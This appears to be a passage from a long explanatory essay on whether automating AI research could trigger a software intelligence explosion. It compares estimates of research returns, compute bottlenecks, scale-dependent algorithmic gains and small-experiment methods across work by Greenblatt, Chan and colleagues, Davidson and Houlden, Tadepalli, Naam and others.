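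Greenblatt considers several explanations. One is that extra staff are less useful in a company that is already large, so he gives NormalCorp only five times as many staff as SlowCorp, but AutomatedCorp 50 times as many as NormalCorp. Another is that a company balances its spending on staff and chips, so a large cut to either might hurt much more than a large increase would help. A farmer with 100 times less water grows far less wheat, but one with 100 times more doesn't grow much extra. Greenblatt doubts that this matters much, because the compute used in AI research has grown more than ten-millionfold since 2012 without researchers or chips becoming useless. This reply is weaker if large experiments are the scarce input, as the earlier argument about near-frontier experiments showed.

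The thought experiment also sets aside serial depth. Taken literally, AutomatedCorp could spend five of its 50 years on a single run with 50,000 chips. The real company would have to finish that run in a tenth of a year on 2.5 million chips, which might not be possible. Greenblatt tells readers to ignore the advantage of having more time for each run, and any trouble SlowCorp would have fitting its runs into a week. His 20-fold speed-up is therefore an estimate of what better labour could do if runs could be as parallel as necessary.

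One reader of the post found this hard to ignore, since ten times as many chips generally won't make a run ten times as fast. The reader proposed a different SlowCorp with 200,000 chips and 50 years, whose staff work only four hours a year. Its total labour is about the same as before, but its chips have as much time as AutomatedCorp's. The reader thought this company would get much more done than the original SlowCorp, though still much less than AutomatedCorp. If so, part of the original SlowCorp's handicap comes from its chips having less time, and that part isn't evidence about the value of labour.

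Another reader objected that SlowCorp does badly partly because its situation is so unfamiliar. It has 625,000 chips per researcher and can't finish an ordinary large training run before its week is over. The industry's methods suit its present ratio of researchers to chips, which has changed enormously, but gradually enough for the methods to adapt. If AI research had always had slow researchers and abundant chips, companies would probably have learned to finish large training runs in a day and to automate far more of the routine tests. The reader thought progress in such a world would still be slower than in ours, but couldn't guess by how much. This is a serious problem for the tenfold guess, which mixes the lasting slowdown from having less labour with the shock of losing it suddenly. A smaller lasting slowdown for SlowCorp would imply, by the same symmetry, a smaller gain for AutomatedCorp.

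Even a 20-fold speed-up might not last. Greenblatt points out that progress could start very fast and then slow down as ideas become harder to find. If AI like AutomatedCorp's arrives before 2032 and speeds up research more than 20-fold, he finds it hard to see how a company going at full speed could make less than three years of overall AI progress in the following year. That minimum is far below the 20 years that the initial speed might suggest.

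### Five researchers and 900 times the labour

People who have run large experiments give a wide range of answers. The fivefold average in the *AI 2027* forecast appears to come from interviews with five researchers in March 2024. The interviews were about a hypothetical company with 30 copies of each employee, all thinking 30 times as fast. The company would have extra compute to run the copies, while its compute for experiments would keep growing at the recent rate. The interviewers asked each researcher about a large project they had worked on, and then about the pace of AI progress as a whole. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) gives their individual answers.

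| Researcher | Speed-up of one past project | Speed-up of overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5x | 1.5x for 3 years' worth of progress, 2x to 2.5x for 10, 3x for 30 |
| 2 | 2x to 10x | 3.3x for 5 years' worth |
| 3 | 8x to 11x, perhaps much more | 20x for 60 years' worth |
| 4 | 10x | 10x for 3 years' worth, 2.5x to 3.3x for 10 |
| 5 | no figure | 3x for 3 years' worth, 5x to 10x for 10 |

Most of the interviewees said the main limit was how long experiments take to run. One said that abundant labour wouldn't bring an enormous speed-up because there was already a backlog of jobs waiting to run. But a backlog is a shortage of chips, which is a different limit from run time. Forethought treats both as a compute bottleneck, so the interviews don't show how much of the limit would remain if chips were plentiful.

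The researchers expected small experiments to gain the most, because writing the code often takes longer than running them. Large experiments would gain less from bug-free code, since teams usually find the bugs at a smaller scale first. One researcher thought eliminating all bugs would make the experimental part of a project only 5% faster, while two others thought it would make that part two to five times as fast. They may have understood "bug" differently. Avoiding bugs saves much more time if they include experiments that turn out to answer the wrong question, and not just mistakes in the code.

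The interviewees disagreed even more about how much companies would gain by shifting staff and chips to the most valuable projects, with estimates ranging from 5% to a hundredfold. One researcher thought companies already used their chips very efficiently, especially in large experiments. Another saw big losses from poor communication and from departments doing work of doubtful value, which copies of one model might avoid. But more workers can also create more work for each other. One interviewee described engineers who all have to review one another's code, so development slows as the team grows. This is the coordination problem in Trammell's model.

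The interviewers found all five researchers through their professional networks. Forethought thinks their views best represent researchers who expect fairly rapid progress. The five also disagreed about whether the speed-up would grow. Researcher 4 expected three years' worth of progress in under four months but thought the next seven years' worth would take around three years, so most of the acceleration would be temporary. Researcher 5 expected the first three years' worth to take a year and the next seven years' worth to take at most one more year.

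## When a speed-up feeds on itself

A speed-up can fade, as Researcher 4's does, or grow, as Researcher 5's does, because AI that does research affects the next round in two opposing ways. It improves the software, so the same chips can run more or better AI researchers. It also uses up the easier ideas and leaves the harder ones.

### The condition for runaway growth

Economists who study innovation have an equation for this balance. Let A stand for the level of a laboratory's software and R for its research input. Then

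pace of software progress = constant × R^λ × A^(−β)

The pace is the proportional growth of A, for example in doublings a year. The exponent λ (lambda) describes the gain from doing more research at the same time. If λ is 0.5, it takes four times the research to double the pace, because researchers get in each other's way and duplicate work. The exponent β (beta) describes how fast ideas get harder to find. Each doubling of A divides the pace by 2^β.

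With a constant research input, progress would therefore slow down. To keep progress steady, a laboratory has to increase R. Each time R doubles, A can double λ/β times before the pace drops below its old level. This ratio is r, the returns to research. At a steady pace, cumulative research doubles as often as R does, so r is also the number of times software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research.

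Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Each doubling of A doubles the supply of AI researchers, which multiplies the pace of progress by 2^λ. It also makes ideas harder to find, which divides the pace by 2^β. Progress speeds up by itself if λ is larger than β, meaning r is above 1. If r is exactly 1, the pace stays constant. If r is below 1, software keeps improving, but more and more slowly.

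This version treats labour as the only input. Research also needs experiment compute, which doesn't grow in this scenario. The simplest way to include it is the Cobb–Douglas function, R = K^e × L^(1−e), where K is experiment compute, L is research labour, and e is the weight on compute (the *a* of the CES formula). A doubling of labour now raises R by only 2^(1−e), so the condition becomes

r × (1 − e) > 1

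The left-hand side measures the strength of the feedback loop. The loop runs away only if compute's weight is below one-third when r is 1.5, or below 17% when r is 1.2.

The Cobb–Douglas assumption favours acceleration, because it sets no ceiling on the gain from extra labour. If labour and experiment compute are complements, that gain has a ceiling, and no value of r gives endless acceleration.

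### A hundred times as much labour

Suppose λ is 0.5 and r is 1.5, which makes β one-third. Software has been doubling every six months. Then AI takes over all the research, and the labour supply grows 100-fold overnight.

That figure is not extreme. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about ten trillion tokens (pieces of text) a day. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. At that rate, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, while frontier companies employ thousands. The estimate assumes that expert-level AI would need no more computing power to run than today's models, and that OpenAI would use all these chips for research.

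If compute doesn't matter (e = 0), the pace jumps tenfold (100^0.5). The loop has a strength of 1.5, so the pace keeps rising. Each doubling of software takes about 11% less time than the one before, and infinitely many doublings would take just over five months in total.

If compute has a weight of two-thirds and the stock of chips is fixed, the same hundredfold increase in labour raises the pace by a factor of only 100^(1/6), or about 2.2. The loop's strength is 0.5, so the pace then falls, and it is back at its old level once software has improved 100-fold.

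| Software improvement since the jump | Pace if e = 0 | Months taken | Pace if e = 2/3 | Months taken | Months at the old pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 10x | 0 | 2.2x | 0 | 0 |
| 10x | 15x | 1.7 | 1.5x | 11 | 20 |
| 100x | 22x | 2.8 | 1x | 28 | 40 |
| 1,000x | 32x | 3.6 | 0.7x | 52 | 60 |

In the second case, progress speeds up without a takeoff. Its pace more than doubles at first, and the laboratory reaches its 100-fold improvement a year early. An observer who measured only the first months might expect the pace to keep rising.

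In practice the laboratory would also keep buying chips, so the pace wouldn't fall forever. In this model, growth in chips sustains a certain pace of software progress even with a fixed number of researchers. A loop of strength x, if x is below 1, multiplies that pace by 1/(1 − x), so a strength of 0.5 doubles it and a strength of 0.9 multiplies it by ten. At a strength of 0.5, if experiment compute grew 3.3-fold a year, software in the example would settle at about 3.4 doublings a year, compared with two before automation. A loop too weak to run away can therefore still speed up progress a lot, for as long as the supply of chips keeps growing.

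### Estimating r from history

The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues (2020) found that sustaining the same rate of progress in fields such as computer hardware, agriculture and drug development has required more and more research, a finding that Chan and colleagues cite. The method is to divide the growth rate of a technology by the growth rate of the research behind it, which gives r. If software doubles three times while research input doubles twice, r is 1.5.

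Anson Ho of Epoch AI and Parker Whitfill (2025) applied this method to three fields of AI, using published research to estimate how fast the number of researchers grew. Their central estimates of r range from about 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% intervals are 1.07 to 3.21 for language models, 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision, and 0.38 to 2.71 for reinforcement learning. Only the interval for language models lies entirely above 1, by a small margin.

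These figures don't account for a fixed stock of chips. Ho and Whitfill put the weight on compute at about two-thirds, based on its share of research spending. The strength of the loop is then a third of r, or roughly 0.4 to 0.6. Even the top of the interval for language models would fall to 1.07.

They also made a separate estimate from OpenAI's data. Since late 2022, its staff had grown about 2.3-fold a year and its spending on compute about 3.7-fold, while training efficiency had improved about threefold a year. If researchers were the only input, these numbers would give an r of 1.3, enough for runaway growth. With a weight of two-thirds on compute, total research input grew about 3.2-fold a year, so r is just under 1. Once compute stops growing, the loop has a strength of only 0.3. Whether the same data put a laboratory above or below the threshold therefore depends on how much of its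 past progress came from more chips.

The weight on compute, e, is uncertain. With a Cobb–Douglas function, the answer to the *AI 2027* poll about working with a tenth of the compute implies an e of 0.22, and Kokotajlo and Lifland's lowered figure implies 0.40. If r were 1.5, the loop would run away at 0.22 but not at 0.40.

Chan and colleagues discuss other problems with counting researchers by their publications. A narrow definition of a field leaves out people elsewhere who contributed to it. For example, many language models use residual connections, a design element that drew heavily on work in computer vision. A broad definition counts people who contributed nothing. These errors matter only if the missing or extra researchers grew in number at a different rate from the rest. If academic research grew more slowly than research in companies, including more of it would raise r.

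Software improvement is also hard to measure. Most studies measure the compute needed to train a model to a given standard, but a laboratory's supply of AI researchers depends on the compute needed to run models, which may fall at a different rate. Most estimates also leave out gains from post-training and better tools, and including them would raise r. But some improvements helped only because models were getting larger at the time. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains at high levels of compute and relatively small ones at low levels. An estimate of r that counts such gains as researchers' work will be too high for a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips.

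### A tenfold acceleration in a year and a half

Chan and 21 co-authors, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities, use the averages of Ho and Whitfill's estimates for the three fields. The averages are 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, so r is about 1.4. For simplicity, they leave out limits on compute and data.

Each doubling of software then raises the pace by 2^0.39, or about 31%, so the next doubling takes 76% as long. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the first nine take about 17 months in total, and progress is then more than ten times as fast as at the start. The calculation starts from today's pace and assumes no sudden jump at the moment of automation, so all of the acceleration comes from feedback.

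Runaway growth depends on r being above 1, but whether it produces a fast takeoff also depends on λ. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling research labour multiplies the pace by about 2.6. Each researcher would then become more productive as more were added, although the same paper lists duplicated effort among the things that could slow progress. With r unchanged and λ at 0.5, as in the example above, each doubling would take 91% as long as the last. The pace would still increase tenfold, but this would take nearly four years, and software would have to improve about 15-million-fold, compared with about 360-fold when λ is 1.40.

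If chips were fixed and had a weight of two-thirds, each doubling would instead take almost one and a half times as long as the one before. A weight of 28% would be enough to stop the acceleration.

Chan and colleagues know that their calculation leaves this out, and describe the evidence on compute as mixed. They accept that the limited data are evidence against a software intelligence explosion if experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs. But researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models to large ones, and they might get better at it. Chan and colleagues conclude that the evidence is consistent with a path to an intelligence explosion, which is a weaker claim than forecasting tenfold acceleration.

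### Naam's weak loop

Ramez Naam, a futurist and science fiction writer, argues nearly the opposite in a September 2026 essay on the blog Noahpinion. He says the loop would need to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. If a self-sustaining loop has a strength of 1, this one has a strength of 0.1 to 0.2 by his account, which is below even the estimates that account for compute. In the model with a growing supply of chips, a loop of that strength would raise the long-run pace by 11% to 25%.

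Naam expects AI eventually to improve itself without human help, but he thinks diminishing returns at every step would still slow progress. Part of his evidence comes from OpenAI's internal research tasks. The company's models succeeded without human help 86% of the time on tasks that would have taken a person less than 15 minutes. In July 2026, they succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of roughly 15 minutes. METR had estimated that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, could succeed at the same rate on coding tasks that take people three hours. Naam acknowledges that the two sets of tasks differ, but he thinks the gap is too large for that difference to explain fully.

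These figures show that AI is still far from doing all the research on its own. They don't show what would happen once it could, which is what r is meant to predict. Naam's *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* cites a more relevant finding, that OpenAI's token use per researcher rose 124-fold while the number of experiments each researcher ran rose only 1.6-fold. If the number of experiments grew as a fixed power of token use, doubling token use would bring only 7% more experiments.

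That is a very weak response, but the number of experiments is a poor measure of what the tokens achieved. A laboratory whose chips are already fully used can use extra labour to choose better experiments, and that gain would not show up in the count. Tokens are also a poor measure of labour, since a model can use many of them on a task that a person would finish quickly.

In the same essay, published in October, Naam disputes the λ of 1.40. He finds that large groups of AI agents solve many problems faster than a few agents do, but help much less with harder problems. In the clearest evidence he found, each tenfold increase in the number of agents brings the same gain or a smaller one. With returns like these, a growing supply of AI researchers could never make up for ideas getting harder to find at a constant rate, so the loop would fade whatever r had been in the past.

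This is a good reason to doubt a λ above 1, but it is weaker evidence about long-run research. A team working on one hard problem for a few hours may run out of useful things to try, while a research programme can give its agents many problems and let them build on the results. Naam grants that there is less experimental data than he would like, and that AI might find better ways to divide up work. His argument also covers only adding more copies of the same AI. Smarter AI could still raise the pace, and he expects runaway progress to require conceptual breakthroughs that large numbers of agents may not provide.

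### Forethought's simulation

The calculations so far hold r constant. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden describe a simulation for Forethought in which r varies. The simulation begins when AI gives a company 900 times as much research labour, as in the *AI 2027* survey. The company's stock of chips stays fixed from then on.

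Four numbers determine each run of the simulation, and Davidson and Houlden draw them at random from ranges that reflect their uncertainty. One is the immediate jump in the pace of software progress, which ranges from 2x to 32x with a median of 8x. Another is the strength of the feedback loop after that jump, which ranges from 0.4 to 3.6 with a median of 1.2 and includes the effect of a fixed stock of chips. A third is how much the pace rises when more labour works in parallel. At the median, doubling the labour supply raises the pace by 23%.

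The last number is how far software can improve before it reaches a limit. Davidson and Houlden estimate that training an AI of this kind might take 10,000 times as much computation as a human brain performs while it learns. They also guess how far learning could improve beyond the brain's, for instance through better data. Allowing a wide margin for error, they estimate that software could improve between a millionfold and ten-quadrillionfold (10^6 to 10^16). The loop weakens steadily as software approaches the limit.

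| Total AI progress, at the recent rate | Chance of it within one year | Chance of it within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years' worth | about 20% | about 10% |

Davidson and Houlden assume that half of recent progress came from more compute. Because the simulation allows no new chips, three years' worth of total progress requires six years' worth of software progress. They advise readers not to trust the exact figures. They conclude more generally that progress averaged over a year could easily be more than three times as fast as before, and might be more than ten times as fast, but they think it won't be 30 times as fast without a major change in how AI works.

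Most of the acceleration in a typical run comes from the initial jump. With the median settings, the jump multiplies the pace of progress by eight. Each doubling after that initially takes only about 3% less time than the one before. The strength of the loop falls below 1 after about a sixth of the distance to the limit, and by then feedback has added perhaps a third, at most, to the pace. So the 60% figure is mainly a forecast of how much a huge supply of labour can do with a fixed stock of chips. Ten years' worth of progress in a year usually requires a strong loop and a distant limit in addition to the jump.

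Davidson and Houlden chose the jump of 8x after comparing several methods. In the survey, company employees estimated 10x overall, but 28x when they estimated the sources of the speed-up separately. The poll about having less compute gave 21x, and a Cobb–Douglas calculation gave 15x. They chose a lower number because weaker AI would already have made some of the easy improvements. But the Cobb–Douglas calculation assumes that labour can always make up for missing chips, and the jump could be much smaller if it can't.

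Making three years' worth of AI progress in one year would be fast, but it might not be a fast takeoff. Davidson and Houlden compare it with the progress made in the three years between GPT-2 and ChatGPT, or between ChatGPT and o3, OpenAI's reasoning model of 2025. They expect that a year which began with AI matching top experts in AI research would end with AI that is significantly superhuman in many broad fields. That would meet the usual definition of a fast takeoff if "significantly superhuman" meant "far superhuman". If it meant less, reaching far superhuman AI might take a second year, and progress could be slowing by then.

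### How 1.4 becomes 1.2

Davidson and Houlden's median of 1.2 for the strength of the loop looks close to the estimates of r from history, but they reach it by a long series of adjustments. They start with an estimate of 1.4 from computer vision, double it because more efficient training also makes models more capable, and raise it again for post-training. Then they lower it because experiment compute stops growing and because researchers no longer get larger machines for which nobody has yet designed algorithms. Finally, they lower it again because they expect returns to get worse before AI can do all the research.

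The table follows these steps, then repeats them with Ho and Whitfill's correction for compute in place of Davidson and Houlden's.

| Adjustment | Davidson and Houlden | With compute weighted at two-thirds |
|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Models also become more capable | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Gains from post-training | 4 | 4 |
| Experiment compute stops growing | 3 | 1.3 |
| No larger machines to exploit | 1.7 | 0.75 |
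| Returns get worse by 2030 | 1.2 | 0.5 |

Changing one assumption lowers the result from just above the threshold to half the threshold. Davidson and Houlden cut r by only a quarter at this step, because they think near-frontier experiments matter most, and growing compute hasn't increased the number of those experiments.

If near-frontier experiments are what matter, the simulation should also account for how well labour can replace them. It uses an elasticity of 1, whereas Whitfill and Wu's estimate for that case was close to zero. Davidson and Houlden can reply that the data behind that estimate are poor and that post-training needs fewer such experiments. Even so, assuming that near-frontier experiments are what matter avoids a large correction to r but makes it more doubtful that labour can easily replace compute.

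The upward adjustments are just as uncertain. The doubling for capability is based on estimated factors of 1.7 from small machine learning experiments and 2.5 from studies of human productivity. Without this doubling, even the first column would end at about 0.6.

### Cheaper AI and more capable AI

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli questions adding both kinds of improvement into one number. In the standard equation, enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli's example is Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. The equation implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than he does.

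Tadepalli's model instead divides research into tasks. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do. Efficiency is how much work AI gets done on those tasks with a given amount of compute. A software intelligence explosion requires both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit the pace of research, and if only capability improves, the laboratory spreads the same AI workforce over more tasks.

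Each requirement has its own version of r. For efficiency, Tadepalli divides growth in the work AI can do per unit of compute by growth in research staff. For capability, he uses METR's time horizons, which measure the length of task that AI can complete. He estimates from the lengths of METR's tasks that each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that still needs people. He counts only the share of the horizon's growth that came from software, which he puts at 46%.

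His central estimates are 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for capability. When he varied the inputs at random, efficiency passed the threshold in 56% of draws, capability in 85%, and both in 49%. He warns that the 49% is only the share of draws from ranges he chose to cover the published evidence, not the probability of an explosion. The more reliable result is that efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of draws.

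Almost half of the uncertainty in the result comes from how fast efficiency improves. Tadepalli combines four estimates of this rate, giving half the weight to the first. Dividing each by his figure for staff growth, about 2.4-fold a year, shows how much they disagree.

| Evidence on efficiency | Improvement per year | r for efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Price of running models, adjusted for cheaper hardware | 3.2x | 1.4 |
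| Compute needed to train language models | 2.7x | 1.15 |
| Compute needed to train image recognition systems | 2.5x | 1.07 |
| Training improvements that help equally at any scale | 1.1x | 0.1 |
| Weighted average | 2.5x | 1.07 |

The very low estimate comes from a study that retrained old model designs with and without particular innovations. The study explained a nearly 7,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. All but a factor of 2.6 came from innovations whose benefit depends on scale. If a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips could find only improvements that don't depend on scale, its progress would soon fade. That assumption is probably too pessimistic, since its researchers could still look for methods that work especially well at the scale they have. But past efficiency gains could be a very poor guide to progress if compute stops growing.

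If Tadepalli's model included experiment compute, with a weight of two-thirds and a fixed supply, the efficiency figure would fall to about 0.36. Even the top of his 95% interval, 2.52, would fall to 0.84, and almost none of the draws would produce an explosion. His model also represents AI with better research taste than any human only as a gain in efficiency, and it never reaches full automation.

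### Why the models disagree

All of these models use similar data, and several use the same estimates of r. They differ mainly in how they treat a fixed stock of chips.

| | Strength of the loop (1 needed to run away) | Effect of fixed experiment compute |
|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | 1.4 | left out of the calculation |
| Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 (0.4 to 3.6) | reduces r by a quarter |
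| Tadepalli | 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52) | left out |
| Ho and Whitfill, adjusted for compute | 0.3 to 0.6 | reduces r by two-thirds |
| Naam | a fifth to a tenth of what it needs | diminishing returns at every step |

The three estimates above 1 leave out experiment compute or correct for it only slightly. Ho and Whitfill's correction would bring all three below 1. The low estimates depend just as heavily on the assumption that historical spending is a good guide to how much compute research needs. If a laboratory learned to test ideas in much smaller experiments, it would need less compute, and the weight on compute would fall.

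Cunningham and colleagues study current research instead of long-run history. They ask when AI would be enough to keep AI progress accelerating without growth in human labour or compute, and try to measure how much improvements in AI speed up the research that produces them. In principle, a company could cross that threshold while people still do part of the work. Chan and colleagues cite this analysis as evidence that the productivity gains from AI haven't reached the threshold, but that newer systems are probably getting close. They add that a good estimate needs figures only the companies have, on how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI researchers.

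An r above 1 might not be enough for runaway growth, even if it could be measured well. In the equation, each improvement raises the research input at once, and the evidence for the equation comes from economies that grow by a few per cent a year. There are two reasons to doubt that it holds at far higher speeds: Trammell's limit on parallel work and the time each round takes. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), calls the latter the generation time, and shows that growth can't reach infinity by a fixed date unless the generation time rapidly approaches zero. Growth can still be faster than exponential without such a date. In AI research, a generation includes the experiments that test whether an improvement works, so the runaway cases above also require those experiments to keep getting shorter.

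## Whether experiments can be made smaller, cheaper or fewer

In all these models, the limits on research depend on how many chips an experiment uses and how many weeks it runs. Laboratories already have several ways to reduce both.

### Learning about large models from small ones

The computation needed to train a language model is roughly proportional to its number of weights multiplied by the amount of text it learns from. A model with a tenth of the weights, trained on a tenth of the text, needs about a hundredth of the computation. If every idea worked equally well at both sizes, a laboratory could test about a hundred ideas with the computation used by one full-sized run.

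Many ideas don't work equally well at every model size, so researchers train models of several sizes and look at how the result changes. A well-trained model's error falls smoothly as its training compute grows, a pattern called a scaling law. On logarithmic axes this is close to a straight line, which researchers can extend to sizes they haven't trained.

Suppose a new method needs a fifth as much compute as the old one in a full-sized run, but its advantage shrinks by a factor of 2.4 each time the run gets ten times smaller. Measurements of the transformer in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) imply about this rate.

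| Size of test run | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | Full size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency compared with the old method | 0.14x | 0.34x | 0.84x | 2.0x | 5x |

A researcher who tried the method only at 1% of full size would reject it. If she also tried it at the two smaller sizes, she would see it quickly catching up with the other method and could predict that it would soon do better. Running both methods at all three sizes takes about 2% of the compute of one full-sized run.

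The prediction can still be wrong, because small runs are noisy and the trend may change in larger ones. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) describes a test of this kind with five compute budgets, the largest a hundred times the smallest. In these runs, a large and varied dataset called the Pile did much worse than an older, smaller one. According to the article, the Pile should eventually do better in bigger runs, because it has so much more text.

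### Fewer and shorter runs

A laboratory can also stop runs that are going badly. Suppose it trains ten variants of an idea for a tenth of the planned run, continues the best three to three-tenths, and finishes only the best one. This takes as much compute as 2.3 full runs instead of ten. The winning run still takes as long as before, so the laboratory saves compute but not calendar time. It may also discard a variant that learns slowly at first but would have won. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, expects researchers to stop more runs early, and to use smaller ones, if compute becomes scarce.

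Choosing experiments better doubled progress in the best-of-four example, and choosing well includes knowing which tests to skip. The Dwarkesh Podcast experiment paired each of seven model designs with each of seven datasets, which took 49 runs. Adding the separate effects of design and data explained 88% of the variation in the results. If the effects had simply added up, 13 runs would have been enough to predict the other 36.

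Changes to a model's design are harder to test separately. Gundlach and colleagues multiplied the gains from individual changes and got 21.7x, but testing the changes together showed a gain of only 7.9x. A laboratory that skipped the combined test would have overestimated its progress by a factor of almost three.

Software progress also makes it cheaper to repeat an old test. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the training time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. METR cites a nearly identical estimate, which includes gains from using the chips better, and another estimate that the cost fell about 75-fold. Either way, a test on a model of that level now costs very little. But GPT-2 is very weak by current standards, and an idea that helps it may do nothing for a modern model. If a laboratory uses its efficiency gains to train a better test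 model instead, the test costs as much as before.

### Gains that grow with scale

The main argument against relying on small tests is that they miss the improvements that matter most. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Other ideas are useful only at larger scale. Training a model to reason would probably have been a waste of time with GPT-2, but it is very important for today's models.

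In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025) divides algorithmic advances into two types. Compute-independent advances help small models and keep helping as models grow. Compute-dependent advances help little, or even do harm, unless there is a lot of compute. He attributes perhaps 99% of historical efficiency gains to compute-dependent advances, above all the transformer.

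The experiments behind this argument were small. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, trained GPT-2-type models with about 50 million and 110 million weights. They compared how many training steps the models needed to reach the same error before and after a change in design. The names in the table refer to parts of a model's internal design.

| Change | Expected type | Efficiency, 50 million weights | Efficiency, 110 million weights |
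|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | independent | 1.84x | 1.42x |
| Rotary position embeddings | independent | 1.87x | 1.35x |
| Both, with FlashAttention | independent | 3.48x | 1.80x |
| Multi-query attention | dependent | 0.67x | 0.93x |
| Sparse attention | dependent | 0.52x | 0.96x |

The two methods that Sanderson and colleagues expected to need scale did better in the larger model, but never beat the unchanged design. The changes that were supposedly independent of scale lost about half of their combined gain when the model roughly doubled in size, so they fit that definition poorly. The large gains, including an estimate of 20x to 50x for the transformer, come from other researchers' published results.

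Josephson doesn't show how he reached 99%. If the published estimates that Sanderson and colleagues collected could be multiplied together, compute-dependent advances would account for 86% to 89% of the doublings in efficiency.

Gundlach and colleagues reached a similar figure with a more thorough method. They wanted to find the sources of a gain estimated by an earlier study, in which algorithms became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed innovations from a small transformer and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most innovations gave less than a twofold gain. They then trained transformers of different sizes, up to 29 million weights, and LSTMs, the leading design before the transformer. The transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at one level of error and 29 times at a lower one.

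Extending these lines to the compute of a notable model in 2023 gives a total gain of 3,360x. Two innovations account for 88% of it, measured in doublings. One is the transformer. The other is a better rule for balancing the size of a model against the amount of text it learns from. (Tadepalli's lowest estimate of efficiency gains seems to come from an earlier version of this study.)

The extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude, which Epoch AI calls heroic. When Gundlach and colleagues made the gap between the two slopes 25% smaller or larger, keeping the lines fixed at a scale they had tested, the total gain ranged from 485x to about 36,000x. Their conclusion that most of the gain depends on scale changed much less.

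Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) uses the earlier version of the study to estimate how fast efficiency would improve at a laboratory whose compute doesn't grow. While compute was growing, efficiency doubled about every seven months. With each training run held at 10^18 operations, it would have doubled about every 13 months, with nearly all of that gain coming from the transformer. Scale may matter more than these figures suggest, because Gundlach and colleagues counted a design called mixture of experts as a twofold gain at every scale. Other studies that Forethought cites put its gain at 7x to 20x and found that it grows with compute.

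A gain that grows with scale can still be visible in a small experiment. Gundlach and colleagues detected the transformer's steeper slope in final experiments that took three days on eight Nvidia V100 chips, which date from 2017, though they already knew which design to test. Their results are better evidence about the benefit of an innovation than about the computing needed to find it. A laboratory with a fixed stock of chips might find the next transformer with little computing and then get only the gain available at its current scale.

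Forethought points out that the history could also be a poor guide in the other direction. If different ideas are useful at each level of compute, there may be more good ideas at the scale of future models than at past scales.

Gains from better training data may depend less on scale. In the Dwarkesh Podcast experiment, six years of progress in data raised efficiency 12-fold, compared with 3.7-fold for six years of progress in model design. Ryan Greenblatt noted that automated researchers could find many such improvements by training models on different data and comparing the results. However, the largest run in the experiment used only 10^19 operations, and Forethought cites a study in which filtering the data helped small runs but hurt large ones. Epoch AI concludes that scale-dependence makes a software intelligence explosion less likely but does not rule it out.

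### What it cost to find past innovations

Barnett estimated how much compute it took to discover 36 innovations used in training two openly available models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each innovation, he added up the compute used in all the experiments reported in the original paper. About half of the innovations would have been possible with no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, and about half with no more than eight H100 chips.

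The experiments behind the transformer, the most important compute-dependent advance on record, took about 4 × 10^19 operations on a machine with eight chips. That is roughly 1/300 of the compute that Gundlach and colleagues assume for a single notable model in 2023. Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no computation because they were faster ways of doing the same arithmetic, though testing them can still take many chips for a short time.

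These figures leave out failed experiments, which could account for most of the compute. A laboratory that tries a hundred ideas to find one that works uses compute on all hundred. The figures also leave out later tests at larger scale, post-training methods, and innovations that companies keep secret. On the other hand, researchers may have used more compute than they needed.

The compute used in experiments grew, but much more slowly than the compute used to train notable models. The compute behind each innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year, excluding innovations that needed almost none. Training compute for notable models grew 4.1-fold a year, according to an estimate that Gundlach and colleagues cite. At those rates, if the experiments behind an innovation used 10% as much compute as training a notable model, that share would fall to about 0.9% in five years.

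### The NanoGPT speed run

The NanoGPT speed run shows what people can achieve when experiments are very cheap. It is a public contest to train a language model with 124 million weights to a fixed standard as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. METR's analysis from April 2026 covers 77 records by 36 contributors. Between May 2024 and March 2026, the contributors cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up.

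METR classified the records by where their ideas came from. Ideas taken directly from papers or software libraries gave a speed-up of 6.7x, adaptations of existing work gave 3.0x, and ideas invented in the contest gave 1.6x. More than half of the doublings therefore came from catching up with existing research. The inventions alone amount to a speed-up of about 1.3x a year, even though anyone with the chips could test an idea in less than an hour.

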